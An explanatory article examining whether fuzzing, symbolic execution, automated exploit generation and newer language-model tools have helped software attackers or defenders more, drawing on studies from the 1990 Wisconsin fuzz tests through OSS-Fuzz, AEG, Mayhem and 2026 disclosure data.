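# Whether automated exploit generation has favoured attackers or defenders in software security

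## How a software flaw becomes an attack or a repair

Automated exploit generation is the use of a program to produce a working attack on other software, with little or no human help. It belongs to a group of techniques that researchers have developed since about 1990 to find, exploit and repair software flaws automatically. Attackers and defenders can both use nearly all of these techniques, so it is not obvious which side gains when they improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the effect of the newest tools uncertain because an AI system that helps an attacker discover flaws quickly can also help a defender find and fix them first. Writers on the subject use "offence–defence balance" to mean how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them.

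A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do what the software's owner did not allow. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the machines it is installed on.

### One flaw, two paths

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a library, a piece of reusable code, that reads image files. A phone maker builds it into a photo app, a newspaper runs it on the server that shrinks readers' pictures, and a clinic has it somewhere in the software that displays X-rays. Every image file records its width and height. The library reserves memory for a picture of that size, but for nine years nobody notices that it then copies in the picture data without checking that the data fit. If a file contains more data than its dimensions call for, the excess overwrites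 whatever is next in memory.

An attacker who wants to exploit this mistake has to find it, work out whether the overwritten memory gives any control over the program, and write a file that takes that control reliably. The file then has to reach a machine worth attacking. To get the mistake repaired, someone has to find it, tell the maintainers and persuade them that it is real. The maintainers then write, check and release a patch, which the phone maker, the newspaper and the clinic may or may not install. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, describes the defensive path in much the same steps.

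An attack and a repair both start with finding a flaw, and both can involve proving that it is real. A maintainer with forty open reports wants to know which of them are dangerous, and a working exploit is the clearest proof. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat finding flaws and proving them real as useful to both sides, and only writing patches as mainly defensive.

Automation has reduced the effort of some of these steps much more than others. Fuzzing automatically tests a program with very many unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Here, a fuzzer would feed the library millions of slightly damaged pictures until one crashed it. Symbolic execution analyses a program with unknowns in place of inputs. If a picture is *w* pixels wide and *h* high, at one byte per pixel, the library reserves *w* × *h* bytes and then copies in *n* bytes. The analysis follows the code to the copying step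 without fixing any of the three values, then passes the condition *n* > *w* × *h* to a solver, a program that finds values that satisfy such conditions. The solver might return a ten-by-ten picture with 101 bytes of data. Symbolic execution takes considerable computation, which is worthwhile where a flaw sits behind conditions that random inputs rarely meet.

Automated exploit generation starts from a flaw, often from a crash, and searches for an input that is more useful to an attacker than a crash. Automatic patching tries to repair the flaw instead. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic repair, divides that work into locating the faulty code, generating a patch and validating it. (The review by Lbath and colleagues has the same abbreviated title, which stands for "systematisation of knowledge".) Most recently, developers have tried language-model agents, which use tools over many steps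 to carry out a task, on every one of these jobs.

| Step | Who needs it | What makes it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both sides | Fuzzing, symbolic execution |
| Show that an input triggers it | Both sides | Fuzzing, symbolic execution |
| Build a working exploit | Attackers; defenders as proof of severity | Symbolic execution, automated exploit generation |
| Deliver the exploit and get past other defences | Attackers | Little in the older tools |
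| Report the flaw and judge the report | Defenders | Little in the older tools; cheap discovery adds to the load |
| Write and check a patch | Defenders | Automatic patching, with fuzzing as a test |
| Install the patch | Defenders | Automatic updates, a separate technology |

### From crash to attack

When the damaged picture crashes the library, the fuzzer has found a bug, but not necessarily one that an attacker can use. The overwritten memory might hold nothing important, or the attacker might be unable to choose what gets written there. Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that a crash alone does not show that an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, an analysis of the economics of bugs, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) describe the stages between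 a crash and a successful attack. A crashing input may give no "primitive", a small, dependable capability such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place. A primitive may not be enough to build a reliable exploit, and an exploit that works every time in a laboratory may still fail against a well-defended target. They think top-end vulnerability research stayed expensive after fuzzing matured because most of the value lay in these later stages, while the tools cut the cost of searching.

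In one experiment, Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to develop exploits for the Firefox browser and got two crude ones. They worked in a test environment with security features removed, and Anthropic noted that Firefox's other layers of defence would have stopped them. Pesoli and colleagues derive a cost of $2,000 per exploit from these figures, which does not include the considerable further work needed to break into a fully protected browser.

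An attacker using the invented flaw would meet similar obstacles. The newspaper may process pictures in a sealed-off compartment, where controlling the library gives him almost nothing. On the phone, he probably needs a second flaw to get out of the photo app. He may instead use a stolen password, because that is easier. In its 2025 study of security breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that 20% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, 22% with the abuse of credentials and 16% with phishing, messages that trick people into letting the attacker in. Pesoli and colleagues conclude from such figures that attackers choose the easiest reliable route, so easier bug-finding need not produce proportionally more attacks.

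Public records indicate that many exploits are never used in attacks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economist's study of software disclosures, Mosk (2026) combined the main public collections and found published exploit code for 16,801 vulnerabilities but recorded exploitation for only 5,718. Of the vulnerabilities published since the start of 2024, attackers are known to have used about 1% within two or three months. These exploitation figures are minimums, because the most valuable exploits tend to be used by actors and against targets that seldom appear in public breach data.

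### From report to protection

An honest researcher who finds the flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainers privately and publishing the details only after they have had time to prepare a fix, commonly 90 days. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the purpose as finding and fixing flaws and distributing the fixes with as little harm to society as possible. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated such disclosures since 1988.

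Reports take time to read, and many turn out to be wrong. According to the *Security bugs* rules of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, most bugs reported through the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs that the sender mistook for security bugs. When Anthropic searched Firefox with a Claude model in 2026, it submitted 112 reports, and 22 proved to be vulnerabilities, so the browser's developers had about five reports to read for each vulnerability.

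An embargo is an agreed period of silence before a flaw is made public. Embargoes vary widely in length. The kernel developers will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14, so that large users can test it and prepare to install it. Any embargo rests on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, but language models seem to have made such independent rediscovery more common. The kernel's rules now require anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, "often on the same day". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) replied to a developer who was tempted to give up embargoes for such bugs altogether. Coopersmith listed the kernel developers and the makers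 of three DNS servers, programs that turn web names into addresses, among those who seemed to agree with that developer.

Embargoed flaws can also become public early. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, leaked a day before their scheduled disclosure, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The first attempts to exploit them came even earlier, four days before the patches, and mass activity began shortly after the patches appeared, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). It is uncertain whether the early attempts succeeded on real systems.

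Much of the evidence that follows comes from two other institutions, the CVE list and bug bounties. A CVE is an entry in the common international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same one. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Apple issue identifiers for their own products, and independent issuers cover flaws that outside researchers report. A flaw can be listed without anyone having attacked it. A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025.

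The image library's volunteers add the missing check and release a new version. The flaw may still remain, as about 7% of 4,080 security fixes were incomplete in one study cited by Lbath and colleagues. If the fix works, automatic updates protect the phones overnight. The newspaper's administrator installs the new version the same week, but the old copy may keep running in memory until she restarts the service, a problem Syed and Khan describe for PHP. The clinic has to wait for its X-ray software supplier to adopt the new library, test it and ship an update. Some connected devices need new firmware or even have to be replaced.

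The patch gap is the period when a patch exists but many machines do not yet have it. In large organisations a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, and Verizon reported that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities already known to be under attack. The gap is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the patched code and see where the mistake was. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is public. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch, but still present on machines nobody has updated, and it can be just as bad for the clinic.

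### Five measures of who gained

"Favoured" can mean several things here, and a tool may help attackers by one measure and defenders by another.

The most direct factor is who finds a flaw first. If maintainers find it before any attacker does and the patch reaches the affected machines, they prevent the attack. The evidence is lopsided because defenders publish their findings and attackers keep theirs secret. Mosk also cautions that the public lists show neither how many flaws people have discovered in total nor how many remain. A more informative figure is the number of flaws that attackers were already using before the public knew of them.

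Exploitation in the wild is the number of flaws that someone has observed and recorded being used in real attacks. It differs from the share of published flaws that are exploited, which can fall without any drop in attacks. If defenders publish twice as many flaws as before and attackers use the same number, the share falls by half.

A comparison of timing uses two measures, time to exploit and time to patch. Time to exploit runs from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first. Time to patch runs from the day the vendor learns of the flaw to the day a fix is available, so it leaves out the patch gap that follows. Averages of time to exploit can mislead. If one flaw is attacked 30 days before disclosure and another 40 days after it, the mean is plus 5 days, which describes neither. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited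 Before It Was Fixed?*, therefore report positive and negative intervals separately. They examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with signs of exploitation and found that open records held a dated patch for 15.7% and the date of the report to the vendor for none, so they could not compute time to patch in the strict sense. For 1,041 of the vulnerabilities, the supposed date of exploitation was a day on which a catalogue added a backlog of entries.

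The price of a working exploit should rise when defences improve and fall when exploits become easier to make. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for ways to break into the Chrome browser. People in the trade said prices had risen because the work was getting harder. Pesoli and colleagues warn against treating such a price as the cost of production, since buyers also pay for exclusivity and will pay less if there is an easier way to reach the same target. The published offers also show only part of a private market.

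Of the five measures, people outside the field care most about harm, and it has to include which organisations are harmed. Attackers could use as many flaws as before but harm clinics instead of phone owners, and the other four measures would not show the change. Access to new defensive tools is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues observe that critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, a constraint that attackers do not face.

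An example with invented numbers shows how measuring by discovery and measuring by timing can give opposite results. The image library has ten dangerous flaws, and its maintainers would ordinarily find four of them before any attacker did. With a new language-model agent that anyone can use, they find eight first, so defenders have gained in discovery. But each of the eight patches is public, and an attacker with the same agent can turn a patch into an exploit in two days instead of twenty. The maintainers write patches no faster than before, so attackers have gained in timing. The phones update overnight, so they are safe from these eight flaws whether an exploit takes two days or twenty. The clinic installs its patches after thirty days. It used to be exposed to a possible exploit for ten days for each of four patched flaws, and is now exposed for twenty-eight days for each of eight. But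 attackers now find only two flaws first, down from six, so whether the clinic is better off depends on which of these openings attackers actually use.

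## Fuzzing, from random inputs to continuous testing

Fuzzing has a longer public record than any of the newer tools. Free fuzzers have been available to anyone for nearly all of that time, so who gained depends mostly on who ran them, on what software, and how soon.

### Random characters

In 1988 a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised that these characters crashed basic programs, which should have rejected them. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, followed this up with a program called fuzz, which produced random characters. They fed its output to 88 utilities, the small standard programs that come with the UNIX operating system. On each of the six versions of UNIX that they tested fully,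 between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or stopped responding.

The group was studying reliability and counted every crash, whether or not an attacker could use it. But one of the most common causes was the same kind of mistake as in the image library, writing past the end of the memory reserved for some data. The Internet worm, a self-spreading program that brought down much of the early internet at about the same time, had got into machines partly through an input routine with this defect. The random characters crashed two more programs that used the same routine.

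Vendors and attackers had equal access to the results. The group gave away its tools, its random inputs and a list of the bugs with file names and line numbers. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) repeated the tests five years later in *Fuzz Revisited*, by which time people had downloaded more than 2,000 copies of this material. The three commercial systems tested both times had improved, and the failure rate of one had fallen from 33% to 18%. Yet about 40% of the bugs from the first study remained in exactly the same form. The group found it hard to understand why a vendor would turn down free improvements, but suggested that fixing small utilities brings little glory and that a large company could take a year to release a fix. Free-software developers, who usually put their names on their programs and answered reports themselves, did much better.

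The group's papers report no attacks that used these bugs, although the bugs were public and went unrepaired for five years. Most utilities process only their own user's input, so an outsider gains little by crashing one. Outsiders could reach the network services, but the group could not crash any of them in 1995.

The experiment has had several follow-ups. Miller and Cooksey's *Fuzz MacOS* mentions a 2000 test of Windows programs, and Miller, Zhang and Heymann returned to the original method after thirty years in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021).

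| Published | Programs tested | Share that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Utilities on six versions of UNIX | 24–33% |
| 1995 | Utilities on seven commercial versions of UNIX | 15–43%, average 23% |
| 1995 | Utilities on Linux | 9% |
| 1995 | GNU utilities, a free set | 6% |
| 2000 | Windows programs, with random mouse and keyboard events | At least 45% |
| 2021 | Utilities on Linux | 12% |
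| 2021 | Utilities on MacOS | 16% |
| 2021 | Utilities on FreeBSD, a free relative of UNIX | 19% |

The studies tested different programs, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, the method was finding bugs in common software three decades after reviewers had been openly hostile to it in 1990. Some of those bugs were years old, and regular fuzzing could have caught them much earlier.

### Outsiders with a short script

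By 2010 security researchers were using equally simple fuzzers on programs that open files from strangers, where a crash matters more. Charlie Miller tested Apple's Preview, Adobe Reader, Microsoft PowerPoint and OpenOffice. His fuzzer was five lines of code that changed one random bit of a document, opened the result and watched for a crash, according to a Forbes report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Dumb fuzzer to discuss 20 security issues in Apple’s PDF renderer* (2010). After three weeks on each program, he had found nearly a thousand distinct ways to crash them. He counted 20 exploitable bugs in Preview and three or four in each of the others, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Run its the fuzz* (2010). Apple's Safari browser used the same code to display PDF files, so visiting a malicious web page could have been enough for an attack.

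The count depends on what "exploitable" means. In slides presented that July, Johnson (2010) and Miller reported more than 60 "exploitable" bugs in Preview, and the quotation marks are theirs. The higher figure may come from an automatic rating, and the 20 may be the bugs that Miller himself had judged exploitable.

Other researchers had similar success. At that year's Pwn2Own, a contest with prizes for breaking into popular products, fuzzing had found every flaw used in the winning exploits, according to Threatpost's *Respect The Fuzzer*. Ben Nagy, another independent researcher, was already lecturing on "industrial" fuzzing, which his *Mini Fuzzer Shootout* (2010) described as "going really fast, then scrambling around, trying to catch up". In 2009 he had fuzzed Microsoft Word and got 200,000 crashes, which he could sort into 61 groups but not examine by hand, so he asked Microsoft for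 help. Four turned out to be exploitable vulnerabilities.

Attackers rarely reveal how they found a flaw, so results like these are the best public indication of what they could have found at the time. One person with a script and a few weeks could find exploitable flaws in products from some of the largest software companies. How many criminals or intelligence services did the same is unknown. An attacker would also have had less work than the vendor once the fuzzer finished, since he could pick the most promising of a thousand crashes, while the vendor had to work out which ones mattered and fix them.

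### Getting past the first check

Random input is a weak test of most programs because they reject it early. The Wisconsin group encountered this problem in 1995 when testing graphical programs. Purely random messages seldom got past the code that checks a message's format. When the group sent random but valid messages, it reached deeper code, and 26% of the applications crashed or hung on input they should have accepted.

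Microsoft dealt with the problem by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution in a tool called SAGE. SAGE runs a program on an ordinary file and records every condition the file satisfies, for instance that the width is less than 5,000. It then reverses one of these conditions, keeps those before it, and passes the set to a solver, which finds a file that makes the program take the other branch. SAGE repeats the process with the new file.

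Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar reported in 2012 that their tool SAGE had found roughly a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had already missed those bugs. The figure is the developers' own, and they did not say how many of the bugs were dangerous. But it is unusually good evidence of a gain for defenders, because Microsoft could repair the bugs before anyone bought the product, without customers having to install a patch.

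Constraint solving is slow, and Microsoft kept SAGE mostly to itself. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, released AFL, a free fuzzer guided by coverage feedback, which takes less computation. AFL adds small markers to the program under test to record which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code and modifies it to produce the next inputs.

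Suppose the image library rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has a one in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about one in 4.3 billion. If the library checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte gets slightly further, and AFL keeps it. AFL then needs to find only the second byte, and so on. If AFL always changed the right byte, it would need about 256 attempts for each, or 1,024 in total. If the library compares all four bytes in a single step, AFL has no partial progress to detect, and a solver does better. In a 2014 demonstration, Zalewski started AFL with a file containing only the word "hello" and ran it on a program that reads JPEG pictures. Within hours, AFL had assembled valid pictures.

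*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a review of 55 studies, treats it as established that guided fuzzing works better than purely random fuzzing. AFL gave both attackers and defenders this advantage, and defenders could use it at least as well as attackers. But open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, needed time to set it up and computers to run it on.

### A fuzzer that never stops

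Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, showed how badly some important projects were short of both. It was in OpenSSL, the free library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and it let outsiders read parts of a server's memory that should have been private. Many researchers pointed out that fuzzing could have found it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In 2016, largely in response, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software on Google's computers.

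A project joins OSS-Fuzz by supplying fuzz targets, short programs that pass the fuzzer's data to some part of its code. Google builds the project with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. Sanitizers help catch flaws like Heartbleed, which reads too much memory and may not cause a crash. OSS-Fuzz then runs several fuzzers continuously on the current version of the code. When a fuzzer finds a failure, OSS-Fuzz groups it with any duplicates and sends the maintainers a private report with the input that caused it. It later checks whether their fix works, and publishes the report after 90 days even if they have not fixed the flaw.

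Continuous fuzzing is important because software keeps changing. A team that fuzzes its product once a year can add a flaw the next day and ship it for a year before fuzzing again. OSS-Fuzz may alert maintainers to a new flaw within days, sometimes before they release the code that contains it.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) put the total at more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. By May 2025 the project's count was over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. These counts are direct evidence on the first measure, who finds a flaw first. Attackers may have known some of the 13,000 already, but once the maintainers fixed a flaw, attackers could no longer use it against anyone who installed the new version.

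The totals do not show how many attacks OSS-Fuzz prevented, because we do not know how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. By Mosk's figure, attackers are known to have used about 1% of recent published vulnerabilities within a few months. Applying that rate to the 13,000 gives roughly 130, but this is little better than a guess. It may be too high, since some of OSS-Fuzz's flaws never reached a released version, or too low, since it leaves out later attacks and those that nobody noticed. Catalogues of exploited CVEs are not a reliable way to count them either. Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues examined 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in 2021 and found that people rarely request CVEs for the vulnerabilities among them.

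More recent figures also suggest that counts of flaws are a poor guide to attacks. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts saw disclosures rise from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months the analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities, more than the 127 in the whole previous year but still a tiny fraction of the flaws that researchers and vendors disclosed. The flaws also vary in severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that in November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service modelled on OSS-Fuzz. The service itself rated 44 of them low and one medium.

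### The cost of searching second

Whether attackers can still benefit from fuzzing software that defenders have already fuzzed depends on how quickly new flaws run out. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied this in 2020 with two coverage-guided fuzzers, almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. In their illustration, each new bug found within 24 hours might require twice as many machines as the last.

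The reason is that the remaining flaws are the ones that inputs rarely trigger. If a single input has a small probability *p* of triggering a flaw, the chance of finding it within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which becomes large only when *n* reaches about 1/*p*. Suppose each flaw in the image library is half as likely to turn up as the one before. Doubling the number of inputs then uncovers roughly one more flaw. If one machine finds ten flaws in a day, two machines find eleven, four find twelve, and 1,024 find twenty. Those 1,024 machines would find the first ten flaws in under a minute and a half.

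Suppose, in this simple model with its invented numbers, that an attacker starts after the maintainers have run 64 machines for a day and repaired the sixteen flaws they found. If he runs the same fuzzer for another 64 machine-days, he finds about one flaw that they missed, because he has only doubled the total machine time. In general, if defenders have used *n* machine-days and the attacker uses *m*, he finds about log₂(1 + *m*/*n*) new flaws. Here his first new flaw takes 64 machine-days, sixteen times the maintainers' average per flaw, and finding two takes 192 in total.

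If the attacker fuzzes first, he has sixteen flaws to himself until the maintainers run the same search. They then find about fifteen of them, since rediscovery takes little computing time. The attacker ends up with about one private flaw whichever side goes first, but if the maintainers are late, he has the other fifteen in the meantime. Fuzzing late is therefore still worthwhile for defenders. Fuzzing is expensive for attackers but not hopeless, since an intelligence service may need only one good flaw and can afford 64 machines for a day.

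All this assumes that both sides search in the same way. A different fuzz target or kind of tool can reach flaws that the first search had almost no chance of finding. Google's *Scaling security with AI* (2024) explains that the manual work of setting up fuzzing often kept maintainers from doing it effectively, and that Google had begun using language models to write fuzz targets. By November 2024 the new targets had reached more than 370,000 further lines of code in 272 projects, and in one project coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. They exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google thinks the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Another had gone undetected in a function that an existing target tested, because running a line of code once does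 not test every state in which it can run.

OpenSSL had prompted much of this effort, yet one of its flaws survived about eight years of continuous fuzzing. An attacker who thought of a new fuzzing target first could have found it. People who read source code closely have always been able to find flaws that fuzzers miss. Mozilla's developers, quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, say language models can do the same, after fixing 271 vulnerabilities that one had found in their browser. Researchers have since directly compared a language model with a fuzzer on V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code.

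### Whether defenders won

In 2026 Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that defenders gained the advantage from fuzzing by industrialising it. They do not think defenders can rely on doing the same against language models. NYU Tandon's notice of the article, *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, summarises their view that guardrails and automated patching alone cannot counter AI-powered attacks costing less than a dollar. For a lasting solution, they recommend building software differently from the start, using programming languages that prevent memory errors, sandboxes that confine a program after a break-in, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code does what it should.

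The claim about fuzzing holds up fairly well for the software that OSS-Fuzz and the largest vendors test. They have found and fixed thousands of flaws there, and Böhme and Falk's result implies that anyone who repeats their searches will find much less for the same money. The rising price of exploits for phones and browsers also supports the claim, but fuzzing does not explain the whole increase, since vendors were also adding sandboxes and other barriers. Pesoli and colleagues are more guarded, writing that fuzzing and the other older tools changed the asymmetry over zero-days without eliminating it.

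Fuzzing spread slowly among defenders. The Wisconsin group was giving away its fuzzer by 1990, and independent researchers were fuzzing on an industrial scale before 2010, but volunteer maintainers had no free service of comparable scale until 2016. Many organisations still do little fuzzing. Wienczkowski cites research showing that the security tests companies run automatically as they build and release software remain shallow, and notes that fuzzing takes too long to fit easily into that process.

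OSS-Fuzz also leaves out much software because it accepts open-source projects, and the makers of routers, cameras, medical devices and corporate security appliances mostly keep their own code private. If a maker does not fuzz a product, outsiders have to fuzz the finished device, which is difficult because its software depends on particular hardware and a memory error may not cause a visible crash. The device may include open-source components that have been fuzzed for years, but its copies are often old.

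Attackers do target this kind of product, which public fuzzing hardly reaches. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and that 48% of them, about 43, were in enterprise technology, the software and equipment that organisations run. A lack of fuzzing does not explain all of these. Enterprise products would attract attackers anyway, because compromising one can give access to a whole organisation. Fuzzers also usually miss some of the flaws in these products, such as a login page that fails to check the password, because they do not cause a crash.

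The Wisconsin group's latest results are slight evidence that much easy testing remains undone. FreeBSD, which is common in storage servers and appliances, had the highest failure rate of the three systems tested. The failures were crashes and hangs in utilities, not proven ways into an appliance, but the group found them with essentially the method it used in 1988. It also tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and three of them hung. A hang can stop a service but does not give an attacker control of the machine, so this result does not count against Cappos and Johnson's advice.

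In the simple model of the image library, the first ten flaws take one machine-day to find, and whoever searches first gets them. If an appliance's maker has never fuzzed it, the first to search may well be an attacker.

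## Research systems that wrote exploits automatically, 2008 to 2014

A fuzzer can find many crashes, but in 2010 a person usually still had to work out which ones an attacker could use. Between 2008 and 2014, David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues built three systems that did part of this work automatically. Their papers raised the fear that attackers would gain most from automation, because the skill needed to write an exploit had kept many people from attacking.

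### Exploits from patches

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, asked how fast a program could turn a security patch into an exploit. They compared the patched and unpatched versions of five Microsoft programs and obtained an exploit for each. They knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws.

| Job of the program | Comparing versions | Generating the exploit | Total | First result |
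|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering web requests | 17 s | 12 s | 28 s | Reads hidden files |
| Drawing graphics | 109 s | 10 s | 119 s | Crash |
| Reading image files | 27 s | 104 s | 131 s | Crash |
| Handling network messages | 157 s | 29 s | 186 s | Freeze |
| Managing lists for web pages | 372 s | 6 s | 378 s | Crash |

The times are for the fastest of three methods, none of which worked on all five programs. They also cover only the change that mattered in each patch, although a simple rule of thumb would have ranked that change first for four programs and third for the other. "Exploit" here means any input that makes the unpatched program do something unsafe. For four of the five programs, the first exploit generated only crashed or froze the program.

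Brumley and colleagues concluded that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit". This was a problem because vendors stagger their patches to avoid overloading their servers. In an earlier study, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the observed computers to check Windows Update for a new patch. If computers check at an even rate, only about one in 300 has done so after six minutes, so an attacker who got the patch early and had an exploit six minutes later would find nearly every machine unprotected. The Slammer worm had already shown that an attack can reach most vulnerable machines within minutes once an exploit exists.

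The group proposed that vendors disguise what a patch changes, distribute it faster, or send it out encrypted and release a short key once most machines have a copy. All three remedies have drawbacks. For instance, computers that are switched off would miss the key, and it is hard to justify holding back a finished fix when some attackers are already using the flaw.

Errata Security, a security consultancy, thought the danger was overstated. In its blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), it counted five steps between a patch and a fully working exploit. The new system automated only one, which usually took a specialist a couple of minutes. Errata Security also pointed out that security companies, and criminal groups in China and Eastern Europe, were already working backwards from patches by hand. For a major flaw, somebody probably had a working exploit within 24 hours.

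Both sides could be right, because the outcome depends heavily on whether a program can complete all five steps. If a skilled person takes a day to complete them, four-fifths of the machines in the Windows example have had a chance to update before the first attack, but if a program takes six minutes, almost none have. Full automation would mainly have hurt people who update promptly. The clinic in the earlier example, which installs its patches after thirty days, is exposed for thirty days with full automation and twenty-nine without it.

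Defenders work backwards from patches too. The Errata blogger had once written filters for a product that blocks network attacks. When the discoverers of the flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish details, he and his colleagues reconstructed the flaw from the patch, wrote an exploit and used it to build a filter for their customers.

### Exploits without a patch

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, built a system that did not need a patch. It searched a program's source code for a flaw and tried to produce an exploit for it. They also set a stricter standard, requiring an exploit to give the attacker control of the program so that he could run his own commands.

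All three systems rely on symbolic execution. In the image library, any file with too much picture data triggers the flaw, but only a few of those files would give an attacker control. Each system searches for an input that both triggers a flaw and does what the attacker wants. For each path through the program that the system examines, a solver either finds such an input or shows that none exists. Researchers had developed this kind of analysis largely to prove programs safe, so better methods of proving software safe may also make exploits easier to generate.

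Avgerinos and colleagues tried AEG on 14 open-source programs and got 16 working exploits, in just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. The group had picked the programs from public lists of vulnerabilities, so the test does not show how often AEG would succeed on a program chosen at random. AEG produced ten of the exploits without help, but the group had to supply some information about the form of the input for the other six. Fourteen of the exploits, including the two that used unreported flaws, were local, which means an attacker must already have some access to the machine to use them.

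AEG needed source code, which most commercial vendors keep private. *Unleashing Mayhem on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) introduced Mayhem, which instead analyses software in the executable form that customers receive. The group tested it on 22 Linux and seven Windows programs, and it produced an exploit for each, taking between two seconds and nearly four hours. Two of the flaws were previously undocumented, and the group reported both to the developers. For ten of the programs, the group gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash. When they shortened crashing inputs, removing a single character was sometimes enough to make Mayhem miss the flaw.

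Systems that work on executable code are useful to both attackers and defenders. A hospital could in principle use one to check a device whose maker publishes nothing about its software, and someone who wants to attack the hospital could use one to check the same device.

### Untrained attackers and long bug lists

Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that people had assumed untrained attackers would find it relatively difficult to discover new flaws and write exploits for them, and that AEG showed this assumption to be unfounded. The claim annoyed some professional exploit writers. Heelan (2010), who had written a master's thesis on the same subject in 2009, responded in *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*, a message to a security mailing list. Heelan called the problem worthy and difficult, but objected that researchers should know real exploit writing well before they announce a change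 in the threat. Vanegue (2010), in the same discussion, praised the formal research but agreed that some claims went too far, because exploitation involves much more than making a program crash.

The experiments support only a modest version of the claim. AEG could write exploits for some simple flaws, a task that had previously taken a trained person. But no untrained person took part, and the system's own developers supplied the hints for six of the exploits. A novice would also have needed a copy of the system.

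The Carnegie Mellon group also argued that the work helped defenders, mainly by showing maintainers which bugs to fix first. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, had more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013. The group tested the idea in *Automatic Exploit Generation*, their 2014 review of the field in *Communications of the ACM*. They fuzzed 1,168 programs from Debian, another version of Linux, for about 13 minutes and got 756 crashes, which came from 52 distinct bugs. They checked the bugs by hand and found that five would let an attacker take control. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five, each in under half a minute.

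Mayhem saves maintainers work. Before using it, they know only that about one bug in ten is dangerous. Afterwards, they have four bugs that are certainly dangerous and 48 others, which they cannot ignore because one of them is dangerous too. Mayhem missed that bug because a single unnecessary condition overwhelmed the solver. In *Automating Kernel Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Generation*, a survey of work on operating-system kernels, Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues (2025) also warn that when a tool fails to exploit a bug, another approach may still succeed.

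In 2013 the group began checking all the programs in the same part of Debian. By the time of the review it had found more than 13,000 bugs, of which more than 150, a little over 1%, were exploitable. By fixing those 150 first, maintainers can remove the most dangerous flaws with a small part of the work. But the review gives no figure for how many they had fixed.

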